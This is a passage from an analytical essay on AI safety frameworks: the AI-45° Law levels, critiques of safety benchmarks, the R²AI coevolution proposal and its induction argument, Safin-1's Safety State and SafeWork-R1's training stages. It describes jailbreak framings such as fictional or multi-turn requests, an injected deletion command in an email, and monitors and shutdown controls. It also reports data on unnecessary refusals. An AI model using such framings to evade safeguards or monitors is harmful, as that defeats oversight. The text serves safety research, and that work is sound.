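The layers also differ in who does the causal reasoning. In mechanistic interpretability a researcher intervenes on the model, whereas in value reflection the model considers its own choices. A model could be easy for researchers to alter and still be poor at predicting the effects of its actions. The analogy therefore gives the layers memorable names and a rough sense of increasing sophistication, but it doesn't establish that developers have to work through them in order.

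### Five levels and a matrix

The five levels of trustworthiness describe what a system does, from observing to working with others. A hospital robot that delivers medicines could illustrate all of them. At level 1, Perception, it reads labels and room numbers correctly. At level 2, Reasoning, it works out that two medicines should not go to the same patient, using steps that a pharmacist can check. At level 3, Decision-making, it stops when someone steps into its path, can explain why it stopped, and lets staff override it. At level 4, Autonomy, it works through the night unsupervised, corrects its own mistakes and keeps within its limits as conditions change. At level 5, Collaboration, it shares lifts and tasks with nurses and other robots under agreed rules, including rules for when their goals conflict.

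This order is better justified than the order of the layers. A robot that misreads labels will reason from false information, and one that reasons badly will make bad decisions. However, the levels also rise with the difficulty of the job, so reaching a higher level is progress only for a system that needs to do the corresponding work. A program that only reads X-rays does not need level 5, just as a low-risk machine does not need a higher Safety Integrity Level.

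Yang and colleagues combine the levels and layers in a matrix. Higher levels rely more on the reflectable layer. Perception needs none of that layer's methods, and Reasoning needs them to a limited extent. Yang and colleagues also place models of the time in the matrix. The language models Llama 2 and 3, Qwen and InternLM use supervised fine-tuning, so they belong to the approximate alignment layer. Adding reinforcement learning with human involvement brings a model into the intervenable layer. All of this work remains at the Perception level, even when developers extend it to images and video.

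The highest-placed model is OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, which reasons at length before it answers. Yang and colleagues place it in a basic form of the reflectable layer and at the Reasoning level because it reviews policies and checks safety as it reasons.

These placements rest on how developers trained the models or designed them to reason. Like a Capability Maturity Model appraisal, they examine practices, not the quality of the product. A policy review during reasoning may make o1-preview safer, but it doesn't establish that the reasoning is consistent and verifiable, as level 2 requires. Two assessors would also struggle to apply the criteria in the same way. Perception trustworthiness requires observations free from bias and inaccuracy, with no permitted error rate, and no existing model literally meets that standard.

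Yang and colleagues leave empirical validation of the framework to future work. Later developments include R²AI, which has five levels from alignment training to verified safety, and SafeWork-R1, a model trained in stages following the AI-45° Law.

### The angle depends on the unit

A more basic problem than missing data is that the slope depends on the units used to measure safety and capability. Suppose a developer's best model scores 60 for capability and 60 for safety, and its successor scores 80 and 70. Safety rose by 10 while capability rose by 20, so the slope is 0.5 and the developer is breaking the 45° law. If the unit of safety were half as large, the same models would score 120 and 140 for safety, the slope would be 1, and the developer would be obeying the law.

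Multiplying safety scores by *a* and capability scores by *c* multiplies the slope by *a*/*c*, so whenever both scores are rising, some choice of units makes the angle 45 degrees. Scoring both from 0 to 100 doesn't fix this, because the size of a point still depends on which questions the test designers happened to include.

Another common way to put different tests on one scale is to give their scores the same spread across a group of models. The slope of the best-fitting line that predicts safety from capability then equals the correlation between them, which cannot exceed 1. It reaches 1 only if the models' scores lie exactly on a rising straight line. A safety test that duplicated a capability test would therefore satisfy the law perfectly.

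One way to give the angle a meaning is to plot capability as the base-10 logarithm of *H*, the damage a system could do when it fails, and safety as the base-10 logarithm of 1/*p*, where *p* is the probability of failure. Expected harm is *H* × *p*, so if *H* becomes ten times larger, *p* must become ten times smaller to keep expected harm constant, for instance 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000. Capability and safety then both rise by one unit, so the line of constant expected harm runs at 45 degrees. Yang and colleagues do not define their axes this way, and the definition would ignore capabilities that don't affect harm. It would also require measurements of real failures and their consequences, which AI safety largely lacks.

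*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks with a scoring rule. In 79 per cent of them, the main or only result was a simple proportion, such as the share of harmful requests that a model refused. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harms, and just 14 of those gave a principled justification. Yu and colleagues point out that halving a model's toxicity score need not halve users' exposure to harm, because nobody has established how the score relates to harm outside the test.

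They show one way to estimate real exposure more closely: multiply the share of requests a model fails to refuse by how often people make such requests. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8 per cent of test requests about self-harm and 95.1 per cent of those involving hate or toxicity. After weighting by how often these subjects came up in a collection of real conversations, the estimates were about 1 and 7 unrefused requests per 100,000 queries, respectively. Estimated exposure therefore differed about sevenfold despite similar refusal rates. These estimates count failures but don't measure the damage each one does.

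### Safety scores that follow capability

Even with agreed units, the vertical axis would need a score that measures safety. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures what it is named after, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) separates several kinds of evidence for it. The tasks should cover the subject (content validity), and the scores should agree with measures of similar things (convergent validity), differ from measures of other things (discriminant validity), and predict later behaviour (predictive validity). Discriminant validity is especially important for the 45° line because, if the safety score partly measures capability, safety will seem to keep pace when only capability has improved.

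In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested this on models from 2024 and earlier. They collected results on a dozen capability benchmarks for 26 chat models and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of those results on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for 70.8 per cent of the variation, and they used it as a single capability score. They then compared how models ranked on this score with how they ranked on each safety benchmark, using a rank correlation in which 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse order. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another.

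In the table, a higher safety score always means safer behaviour.

| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, in research on supervising AI | 0.888 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.822 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.812 |
| MT-Bench | Giving conversational answers that people prefer | 0.787 |
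| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding social stereotypes | 0.285 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting attacks written by people | −0.314 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −0.499 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the answer a user prefers | −0.668 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.875 |

About half of the safety benchmarks followed capability closely. Ren and colleagues call presenting such capability gains as safety progress "safetywashing". Bigger models do better on ETHICS because they know more about moral norms, but a model can recognise a norm and still break it. The negative result for weapons knowledge is true almost by definition, since a model that knows more biology will usually know more dangerous biology.

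A property with a high correlation can still be valuable. If larger models repeat fewer falsehoods, users benefit. Ren and colleagues conclude that safety researchers should concentrate on problems that won't go away as models grow. They also warn that a low correlation doesn't guarantee a good benchmark.

The choice of safety benchmark can reverse the direction of a trend plotted against the 45° line, which is more serious than the change in steepness that a different unit can cause. The safety scores of 2024 models would generally rise with capability if the safety axis used ETHICS, but would generally fall if it used the sycophancy test.

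### What newer tests of the benchmarks found

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 of the benchmarks for the main analysis. They grouped the benchmarks by what each is meant to measure, then checked whether benchmarks in the same group ranked models similarly. Capability benchmarks generally did. Benchmarks of bias, of refusing harmful requests and of detecting unsafe content often did not, and some pairs had correlations near or below zero. The pattern held for models released before October 2024 and for later ones. Desai and colleagues do not treat it as proof that the tests are bad, because safety may consist of several properties that don't necessarily improve together.

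For example, models that scored higher for refusing harmful requests tended to score lower for answering harmless ones. Combining these into a single safety score requires deciding how many unnecessary refusals are acceptable to prevent one harm, and a hospital and a games company could reasonably decide differently. Even the refusal of harmful requests may involve more than one trait. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) examines whether it exists as a single trait that HarmBench, a well-known benchmark, could measure.

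Desai and colleagues also found that some benchmarks labeled as safety tests measure capability. In one question from BBQ, a bias benchmark, Maria and John often go to the gym, and the model must say who is strong. The correct answer is that there is no way to know. A model may answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. Model rankings on BBQ accuracy were closer to those on reasoning benchmarks than to those on other bias benchmarks, although companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias. Benchmarks scored in the same way also tended to rank models similarly, and a shared scoring method predicted agreement better than whether the benchmarks were said to measure the same thing.

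A smaller study looked at AI agents. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, compared four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model whether recorded actions were unsafe. Its main score is F1, which combines how many unsafe records a model catches with how often its "unsafe" verdicts are right. If a share π of the records is unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" gets

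F1 = 2π / (1 + π).

With 52.7 per cent of records unsafe, that comes to 0.690, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models with valid results. Unlike the program, all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent.

The link to capability also depended on the scoring rule. Wang and colleagues compared R-Judge results with MMLU, a general knowledge test. The correlation was 0.71 when they gave equal weight to safe and unsafe records, and 0.16 when they scored only the safe ones. Safety rankings also differed between benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, had the best safety score of 18 models on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, but it correctly recognised only 4 per cent of R-Judge's safe records. AgentHarm's score does not separate refusing a task from trying and failing, so a weak model may look safe because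 it is unable to complete the task.

AgentHarm did correlate with a separate test of resistance to attacks (0.72 after adjustment for general knowledge), so both probably measure willingness to comply with harmful requests. Wang and colleagues call their analysis exploratory, and its samples were small. An apparent trade-off between two of the benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, disappeared when they extended the comparison to 18.

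### The line as a rough warning

The best defence of the AI-45° Law is that it doesn't need to be exact. If capability is rising quickly while safety is flat or falling, developers should worry, whatever the angle. This comparison doesn't depend on the choice of units, because changing units can't turn a flat or falling trend into a rising one.

Concordia AI reported a pattern of this kind in *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. Its report for the third quarter of 2025 gave capability and safety scores to models from 15 developers in four areas of risk. Reasoning models scored far higher than other models for capability but about the same for safety. They also made up most of what Concordia calls the Risk Pareto Frontier, the set of models for which no other model is both more capable and less safe. The frontier depends only on the order of the scores, so rescaling either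 score doesn't change which models are on it.

The finding still depends on what went into the safety score. Concordia's tests cover refusal of dangerous biology and chemistry questions, resistance to attacks, and honesty, which are at least closer to behaviour than a test of moral knowledge. Shanghai AI Lab likewise reported that newer models had gradually declining safety scores for cyberattacks, persuasion and collusion between AI systems. But its cyber tests measure whether a model can carry out an attack, so the decline there probably reflects rising capability more than weaker safeguards. Consistent with Concordia's result, no company scored above C− for existential safety in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

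Safety has therefore probably lagged behind capability in several important respects. The size of the gap is much less certain, and it varies between developers. Concordia found consistently low risk in the GPT and Claude families, while risks from some other families rose sharply. A developer could examine such results one risk at a time to decide which safeguard to improve before releasing a more capable model.

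## R²AI's five levels from alignment training to verified safety

In September 2025, less than nine months after the AI-45° Law, Shanghai AI Laboratory published a second maturity model that extends the first. *R²AI* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes five levels, from ordinary alignment training to mathematically verified safety. Chaochao Lu and Bowen Zhou worked on both papers. Both are position papers and report no experiments. The name stands for "Resistant and Resilient AI". Resistance is the ability to withstand known threats, and resilience is the ability to recover from unforeseen ones and improve as a result.

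### "Make AI Safe" and "Make Safe AI"

Sun and colleagues divide safety research into two approaches. "Make AI Safe" means improving the safety of an existing model through alignment training, red teaming and guardrails. They accept that these methods reduce known risks but consider them reactive, brittle and expensive. "Make Safe AI" means designing a system to be safe from the start. Their examples include formal guarantees, Scientist AI, and Tool AI, which avoids giving a system goals of its own.

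ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted the paper in 2026 under the title *Position: Safe AI Should be Resistant and Resilient in an Evolving World*. In their conference slides, Sun and colleagues present the two camps as opposites.

| Make AI Safe | Make Safe AI |
|---|---|
| Patches after the fact | Built-in safety |
| Reaction to known threats | Preparation for changing risks |
| Offline fixes | Continuous adaptation in use |
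| Safety as an add-on | Safety as a capability |
| High cost of defence | Low cost of defence |
| Failure under irreversible risks | Resilience at all levels of risk |

The first four rows describe ways of working, but the last two describe results. A team could build safety in from the start and still find that it costs more than a filter or fails in a disaster. Sun and colleagues give no cost figures, so the lower cost is a prediction.

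They also think that existing versions of "Make Safe AI" fall short, because designers can't foresee every danger in an open world. Engineers might prove that a delivery drone never flies within two metres of a person, then learn that thieves are using its camera to find empty houses. The proof would still be correct, but it would cover only the drone's distance from people.

Sun and colleagues therefore propose "safe-by-coevolution", in which a system keeps learning from attacks how to stay safe as its capabilities grow. They compare this to an immune system, which learns from the germs it meets. They acknowledge that the comparison is limited because a species can survive the death of some of its members, while a single failure of a very powerful AI system might be irreversible. The system would need to learn about the worst dangers in simulation, much as a vaccine prepares the body for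 a disease it has never had.

Jin and Lee (2025), who are outside this group, similarly argue in *AI Safety Must Embrace an Antifragile Perspective* that fixed tests cover too few scenarios and that developers should use today's surprises to prepare for larger ones. Their argument supports the general case for adaptation, but not any particular sequence of levels.

The proposal's treatment of goals is more contentious. Sun and colleagues accept that AI is most dangerous when it combines intelligence, the ability to take consequential actions, and goals of its own. Scientist AI and Tool AI leave out the goals. Sun and colleagues would instead let a system form goals under constant safety supervision, because they think stable goals would keep its behaviour consistent in new situations. They concede that such goals could drift or settle on a poor substitute for what people wanted, and they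 propose testing how the system forms them. Applying Trevor Kletz's approach to chemical plants would mean first asking whether the system needs its own goals at all. For many uses, such as estimating the risk of an earthquake, it probably doesn't.

### The five levels

An AI agent that looks after a company's databases can illustrate the levels. The danger is that it deletes records nobody can replace.

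At level 1, Alignment, developers train the model to behave as people want. They might fine-tune it on examples in which an assistant asks permission before deleting anything, or use reinforcement learning from human feedback. They can also edit particular facts stored in its weights or use "activation steering", which alters its internal signals as it runs. Sun and colleagues consider such alignment static, so developers have to update it as new tasks and attacks appear.

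Reaching level 2, Intervention, requires a way to monitor the agent and stop it. A monitor could block any command that would delete more than 100 records, and an operator could shut the agent down. Researchers could also use mechanistic interpretability to find and disable an internal feature that leads to reckless deletions. This level depends on reliable warnings that arrive early enough to prevent the deletion.

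At level 3, Mimetic Reflection, the model itself reasons about the risks. "Mimetic" means it learns this by imitating behaviour already known to be safe. Before deleting a database table, the agent might consider what would happen if last night's backup had failed, and check the backup first. An agent that does this would need less constant supervision.

Level 4, Evolutionary Reflection, requires the safeguards to change with experience. For example, if an attacker hides a deletion command in a customer's email, the agent and its defences should learn from the attempt and become harder to fool. Sun and colleagues want this adaptation to be largely self-directed and to keep pace with the agent's growing capabilities.

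Level 5, Verifiable Reflection, adds mathematical proof. For instance, the agent would have to prove that none of its permitted commands can destroy the only copy of a record. In Sun and colleagues' scheme, Levels 1 and 2 provide resistance, and Levels 3 to 5 provide resilience.

Like the 2024 levels, these have no clear pass mark, so assessors could disagree about whether an agent that checks the backup before half of its deletions has reached level 3. Levels 4 and 5 are also hard to combine, because a level 4 system keeps changing. Its designers would have to repeat the level 5 proof after each change, or prove something about every change the system could make.

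### A harmful request inside R²AI

R²AI is also the name of a proposed system for putting coevolution into practice. Suppose a user asks a chatbot built this way to write a novel scene in which a character makes poison gas from cleaning products, with accurate quantities.

The request first reaches the fast safe model, a lightweight filter that combines fixed rules for known attacks with small detectors for particular threats. It would block a plain request for the recipe. The fictional setting makes this one ambiguous, so the filter passes it on with information about the possible risk.

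The slow safe model is the large model that writes the answers. It should assess what a reader could do with the text, and perhaps write the scene without the quantities. The draft then goes back to the fast model for a final check before the user sees it.

If both models miss the danger, the user gets a working recipe. If someone reports it, the developers log the case and use it to update the "safety wind tunnel", a simulated environment for attacking the system. There, another model, the attacker, produces variations on the request, such as asking for a stage play or approaching the recipe gradually over ten harmless-looking messages. It can target the filter, the large model or both.

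A verifier checks whether each response breaks the safety rules. Depending on the task, it could be a set of rules, a classifier trained on past failures or a formal checker. Its verdicts become training data for both models. The fast model can receive a new detector quickly, while the slow model learns more general lessons through reinforcement learning.

The verifier is a weak point in this loop because a classifier trained on past failures may not recognise a new kind. It could then mark a dangerous answer as safe, and training could make similar answers more likely. User reports would help with visible failures, but someone who wanted a dangerous answer is unlikely to report it.

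Sun and colleagues describe the relationship between the two safe models as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader chooses first and a follower responds. The slow model leads, and its policy *s* is chosen to maximise some measure of long-term value, *V*(*s*, *f*(*s*)), where *f*(*s*) is the fast model's best response. Sun and colleagues describe the game in words and don't specify *V*, but the choice matters. If *V* measures only the safety of the two models together, the slow model may learn to leave obvious attacks to the fast model. That would be efficient, but anyone who obtained the slow model alone would have a less safe model than its results in the full system suggested.

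More serious failures trigger "reset-and-recover". If the chatbot crosses a red line, for example by helping to plan a gas attack, the system halts. It then uses trusted earlier versions of its components to diagnose the failure, redefines what counts as safe, and rebuilds a version that meets the new definition. In the Swiss cheese model of accidents, every layer of defence has holes, and disaster follows when the holes line up. Reset-and-recover extends this model by using the earlier versions as extra layers.

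Earlier versions of a model are useful as layers of defense only if they don't share the current version's weakness. Reverting to the May version will help if a June update introduced the weakness, but not if every version has been vulnerable to fictional framing. Reverting also can't undo an attack that has already happened.

### The induction argument

Sun and colleagues offer a short proof that coevolution can keep a system safe indefinitely. They write Aₜ for the system at development step *t* and M for the "safety margin", the conditions under which it counts as safe. C is the coevolution process that turns one version into the next. The proof has two premises:

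1. At some step t₀, the system is safe: Aₜ₀ ∈ M.
2. Every upgrade of a safe system produces a safe system: if Aₜ ∈ M, then Aₜ₊₁ = C(Aₜ) ∈ M.

It follows by mathematical induction that Aₜ ∈ M for every *t* from t₀ onwards, because Aₜ ∈ M holds at t₀ and, whenever it holds at one step, it also holds at the next.

The logic is sound, and programmers use the same method. To prove that a bank's software never lets a balance go below zero, they can check that the opening balance isn't negative and that no deposit, withdrawal or transfer can make it negative. This works because the software allows only a few kinds of operation, all known in advance. Developers can't list every possible upgrade to an AI system in the same way. The next upgrade might add new training data, a new design, or access to tools that didn't exist when the developers defined the safety margin.

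The first premise is demanding for a large language model, but it concerns one system that people can examine before going further, and developers could satisfy it by starting with something simple. The second premise covers every later upgrade, including upgrades to systems far more capable than any that exist today. Once the first system is safe, saying that every upgrade preserves safety is equivalent to saying that every later system is safe, so the proof assumes the difficult part of its conclusion. Sun and colleagues call both premises hypotheses and suggest that adversarial testing and feedback could make the second one true, but whether these methods can do so is the main unsolved problem.

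As written, the second premise is also true of a process that changes nothing, because if C(Aₜ) = Aₜ, a safe system stays safe. The formal statement doesn't require capability to rise, although that is the purpose of coevolution. A useful version would require C to make systems more capable while keeping them safe.

Small doubts about the second premise compound quickly. If each upgrade independently preserves safety with probability *p*, the chance that all *n* upgrades preserve it is pⁿ.

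| Chance that one upgrade preserves safety | After 10 upgrades | After 100 upgrades | After 1,000 upgrades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% | 37% |

One hundred upgrades is a realistic number for a system that adapts continually. A fast model that received a new detector every week would exceed it in two years, although most of those changes would be less risky than retraining the large model.

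Upgrades may not be independent. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the method is flawed and will fail at the first upgrade, and a 99 per cent chance that it always works, the probability of surviving 100 upgrades is 99 per cent. Dependence can also hide problems, because a verifier that cannot detect a fault may approve it in every version. The figures in the table are not forecasts for any real system, but they show how far a nearly true premise can fall short of one that is always true.

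For safety to last indefinitely, the risk has to shrink as development continues. If upgrade *t* fails with probability qₜ, and the upgrades are independent, the chance of never failing is

(1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)(1 − q₃)…

When every qₜ is below 1, this product stays above zero only if the qₜ have a finite sum. A constant risk, however small, eventually leads to failure. If the risk starts at 1 per cent and halves with each upgrade, the chance of ever failing is about 2 per cent. Coevolution could therefore work in principle, provided developers get better at making safe upgrades faster than the upgrades become harder to check.

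Sun and colleagues have some reason to hope for this, because they expect the system's internal evaluators, which reason about causes and consequences, to improve along with the rest of the system. But these evaluators are also meant to keep the adaptation moving towards safety. If they start with a mistaken standard of safety, the loop may make them better at enforcing it. An independent check from outside the loop would reduce that danger, but it would rely partly on the human oversight that Sun and colleagues expect to fall behind.

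### What a reset does to the proof

If the second premise were true, a system that started inside the safety margin would never leave it or need a reset for doing so. Reset-and-recover is a sensible precaution because the premise may be false. Once a reset happens, the original conclusion that every later system stays within M is also false.

A weaker claim still holds if the developers replace M with a new margin, M′, and build a system that satisfies it. The induction can then start again, and its conclusion will hold until the next failure. Over the long run, this guarantees only that, between failures, the system satisfies whichever margin is in force.

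The value of this guarantee depends on how the margin changes. If each new margin keeps all the old requirements and adds one for the new threat, the standard rises over time. But developers could also satisfy the guarantee by dropping the requirement that the system failed. Sun and colleagues expect each new margin to account for new threats, but they include no rule against weakening it elsewhere. Such a rule couldn't be absolute, because some requirements turn out to be mistaken. Developers could still publish each change and have outsiders review any that weakens a requirement.

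A system can also stay inside the margin and cause harm that the margin doesn't cover, like the delivery drone whose camera helps burglars. The induction doesn't address such failures because it only concerns whether a system satisfies M, not whether M is a good definition of safety.

Resets could nevertheless reduce risk considerably. Suppose each upgrade has a 1 per cent chance of making the system unsafe, and developers detect and reverse nine out of ten such failures before anyone is harmed. The chance of an uncaught failure is then 0.1 per cent per upgrade, and the chance of getting through 100 upgrades without one rises from 37 to 90 per cent. Most of the benefit comes from detecting failures early, and developers could measure how well they do this by planting faults and counting how many the verifier finds.

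### Whether the levels come in order

The five levels start inside the model with alignment training, move outside it with level 2's monitors and shutdown controls, and then move back inside. Sun and colleagues describe them as a progression from externally imposed safeguards to internal, self-evolving and verifiable safety, but that description doesn't fit the first two levels.

Sun and colleagues name reinforcement learning from human feedback and guardrails as typical of "Make AI Safe", the approach they call brittle. Yet the first two levels of "Make Safe AI" include the same training, along with monitoring that works much like a guardrail. A company that only trained its model on human feedback and monitored the outputs would therefore appear to qualify for level 2 while still following "Make AI Safe".

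Training on human feedback has changed position since the 2024 ladder. Yang and colleagues counted it as intervention, the second of their three layers. Sun and colleagues put it on the first of their five levels because they consider the result static and based on correlations. They also list activation steering under alignment, although it alters a model's internal features, which Yang and colleagues treated as intervention.

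There is a good case for the new arrangement. Level 2 now covers controlling a system while it runs, which is a clearer idea than the old middle layer, and designers of a young maturity model should be free to correct it. But a rating is now hard to interpret unless the assessor says which version of the levels they used.

Sun and colleagues would probably reply that the levels are cumulative. They describe resilience as building on resistance, so a level 5 system would still have its alignment training and its monitors. On this reading, the rival camp's methods are dangerous only when developers rely on them alone. That would explain why the fast safe model is itself a filter, and it agrees with chemical engineers' advice to combine several kinds of protection.

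The reply is reasonable, but it weakens the contrast between the two camps because the proposed system needs both guardrails and intrinsic safety. Sun and colleagues even suggest that R²AI could supervise other AI agents from outside, which would make the whole system a guardrail for those agents.

Accumulation also doesn't mean that developers must add the levels in this order. An email provider can retrain a spam filter every night on the latest spam, which gives it some of level 4's adaptation without level 3's reasoning about consequences. The verified lift controller has level 5's proof without level 4's adaptation. A better argument for the order is that a system that directs its own learning may adapt in a dangerous direction if it can't judge risks, but this only supports putting level 3 before level 4 in systems of that kind.

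Making verification the top level, level 5, conflicts with the coevolution process, which begins with a system whose safety developers can already verify. Sun and colleagues cite the same programme of formal guarantees for both the starting point and level 5. They could answer that the starting margin may be less ambitious, such as rules for one domain or limits on behaviour that developers can check. That would remove the contradiction, but verification would then run through the whole process and grow stronger, rather than being a final stage.

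The 2026 slides give the formula "Safe AI = Resistance × Resilience × Evolutionary Capability". The terms have no units, so nobody can calculate the result. Taken as a metaphor, the formula implies that a system with no resistance isn't safe, however well it adapts. It also puts the three properties in no particular order, so it fits a profile of three scores better than a ladder of levels.

### Safety that developers can detach

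The R²AI programme has led to further work. *ReSI*, published in October 2026, uses the programme's terms in its subtitle, *Recursive Safety Improvement toward Resistant and Resilient AI*. A month earlier, Shanghai AI Laboratory released a family of models intended to build safety into the model's own computation. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) call this aim "Safety from Within" in *Safin-1* and treat it as another name for "Make Safe AI". Youbang Sun and Chaochao Lu, who both worked on R²AI, led the project.

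Safin-1 is a language model that keeps a running summary of the text it has processed. It saves a copy of this summary every 512 tokens (words or parts of words), and a component called a router chooses which copies to consult as the model continues. Zhang and colleagues added a "Safety State" to the saved copies, which has the same form but gets its contents from training. They froze the rest of the model and trained only the Safety State, using 1,000 harmful requests with safe responses and 915 harmless requests with helpful ones. They presented each request at three context lengths so that the Safety State would also work in longer conversations.

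For comparison, they used the same data to train with LoRA, a common method that adds a small set of adjustable weights. The table gives averages from five tests of resistance to attack, one test of unnecessary refusals and four tests of capability. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Successful attacks | Harmless requests refused | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, no addition | 6.65 | 8.60 | 71.61 |
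| with Safety State | 3.84 | 9.00 | 69.86 |
| with LoRA | 5.33 | 13.60 | 69.05 |
| 35 billion parameters, no addition | 5.89 | 17.60 | 82.07 |
| with Safety State | 2.81 | 19.60 | 78.64 |
| with LoRA | 3.04 | 27.60 | 79.36 |

The Safety State cut successful attacks by about half in the larger model and by somewhat less in the smaller one. LoRA did almost as well against attacks in the larger model, so the Safety State's clearer advantage is that it caused far fewer unnecessary refusals. It also lowered the larger model's capability score by 3.4 points. This is the familiar trade-off between safety and capability, whereas coevolution is supposed to improve both together.

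Zhang and colleagues use "from within" to describe where the model stores and uses the safety training; the examples still come from outside. Developers can attach or remove the Safety State without changing the rest of the model. This is convenient, but an attacker who gains access to the weights can do the same, so Zhang and colleagues say that the Safety State needs protection against removal and tampering. In Kletz's terms, the Safety State is closer to insulation than to a non-flammable material.

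On the R²AI ladder, the training method belongs at level 1, because the Safety State learns by imitating example answers and then stays fixed unless developers retrain it. So a safeguard can be built into a model's internals and still rank at the lowest level of a ladder meant to lead towards intrinsic safety. The experiment didn't include repeated upgrades, so it provides no evidence on the second premise of the induction. Zhang and colleagues also didn't test attacks that adapt to the defence, which are the main reason for wanting coevolution.

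## SafeWork-R1: a model trained in stages for safety

Shanghai AI Laboratory ran a training experiment between its two position papers. *SafeWork-R1* (July 2025) describes four stages of further training for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an existing model that reads text and images. The laboratory calls the procedure SafeLadder and the resulting model SafeWork-R1. It wanted safety and capability to improve together, as the AI-45° Law requires, and the model to consider safety as it reasons. In a summary also titled *SafeWork-R1*, Xuhong Wang (2025), one of the project's leaders, contrasts this with "superficial post hoc refusal layers".

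SafeLadder's stages are steps in training, not levels of maturity. They include no criteria for rating other systems, and they match neither the three layers of 2024 nor the five levels of R²AI. A good result would show that the whole procedure made a particular model safer, but not that AI systems in general have to develop in that order. The researchers also began with a finished model, so the safety training was a late addition.

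### The four stages

The first stage prepares the model to reason at length. The researchers started with worked solutions in subjects such as advanced mathematics and logic, and had stronger "teacher" models write more. When a problem included a picture, they described it in words so that a text-only teacher could solve the problem. They discarded solutions with wrong answers. When they couldn't check an answer, they kept only the solutions that a scoring model rated highest. Then they trained the model to imitate the remaining examples.

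The second stage is reinforcement learning with several goals at once. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and each answer *y* to prompt *x* receives a reward *R*(*x*, *y*). Training uses the answer's "advantage",

A(x, y) = R(x, y) − average reward for prompt x,

to make better-than-average answers more likely and worse ones less likely. Limits on each update keep the model from changing too abruptly.

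The reward is a weighted sum of four parts. Suppose a user sends a photograph of bottles under a sink and asks which to mix for a stronger cleaner. An answer can earn reward for attending to the bleach and ammonia in the picture, for being helpful, for giving its reasoning before its conclusion, and for meeting the requirements of the task, which here include not recommending a poisonous mixture.

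The researchers trained general capability first, then safety, values and capability together. They chose this order because they had noticed that models tend to lose their safety training when later trained on harder tasks, and because they expected a more capable model to recognise dangers more easily. They also reworded unsafe questions with synonyms and rearranged sentences to prepare the model for jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round safety training).

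The third stage rewards shorter reasoning, because a model may refuse to explain how to make a bomb but mention sensitive details in the reasoning before the refusal. The researchers split the answers to each question into a shorter half and a longer half, then give the shorter answers a small bonus and the longer ones a small penalty. If every answer earned a reward of 1, the bonus and the penalty would both be 0.025, so brevity counts for much less than being right. They use this method only on general questions, so any gain in safety from brevity would have to carry over from those questions to safety questions.

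Some outside evidence suggests that reasoning can make a model less safe. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) tested two small models on undisguised harmful questions, with reasoning on and off. Turning reasoning on lowered the share of safe responses from 99.0 to 97.3 per cent for Qwen3-8B and from 99.8 to 75.0 per cent for Pangu-Embedded-7B. But the size of the effect varied greatly between the two models, and this test did not compare long reasoning with short.

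In the fourth stage, the model learns to search the internet and to say how confident it is. At each step it can think, search or read a source, and it updates its confidence as it goes. Training aims for high accuracy, *R*, while keeping *U*, a measure of how reliable the stated confidence is, at 0.9 or above. The quantity it works with is

L = R + λ(U − 0.9),

where λ is the weight on reliability. The weight grows when *U* is below 0.9 and shrinks when *U* is above it, so the researchers don't have to guess the right balance in advance.

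### Three verifiers

Simple rules can check the answer to a mathematics problem but cannot check whether advice is safe, so the researchers trained three verifiers to supply rewards for safety, values and knowledge.

The safety verifier is a fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters. To make its training data, the researchers had other models answer risky questions, and people sorted the answers into six categories, including safe refusals, safe answers with a warning, unsafe answers and unnecessary refusals. The data included about 45,000 examples combining text and images. The researchers also used 20,000 harmless questions, with both helpful answers and refusals, to train the verifier to recognise excessive caution.

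The value verifier classifies answers as good or bad when values conflict. Its score is the probability it assigns to the word "good", so a borderline answer receives less reward than a clearly good one. The knowledge verifier penalises lucky guesses. If a model answers a chemistry question correctly once but gives different answers on other attempts, it was probably guessing, so the researchers used such correct answers as bad examples.

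The safety verifier correctly judged 85.69 per cent of the answers in the laboratory's own test set but still misjudged about one in seven. GPT-4.1, the best of the nine other models tested, scored 77.85 per cent. On SIUO, a benchmark in which harmless text and a harmless image become dangerous in combination, the verifier scored 88.62 per cent, while Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 98.20 per cent without the verifier's special training.

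### Results against the base model

The first two descriptions in the table follow *SaFeR-ToolKit* (2026), a later study that uses the same benchmarks. All scores are percentages, and higher is better.

| Test | What earns a high score | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | SafeWork-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench | Staying safe when an image accompanies a harmful request | 70.4 | 92.0 |
| MSSBench | Judging whether the image makes a question unsafe to answer | 53.8 | 74.8 |
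| SIUO | Noticing danger in a combination of harmless text and image | 38.2 | 90.5 |
| XSTest-Safe | Answering harmless questions that sound dangerous | 91.2 | 99.2 |
| Average of these four | | 63.4 | 89.2 |
| Single-turn attacks | Giving a harmless response to one hostile message | 79.38 | 95.42 |
| Multi-turn attacks | Giving harmless responses throughout a hostile conversation | 60.62 | 90.24 |

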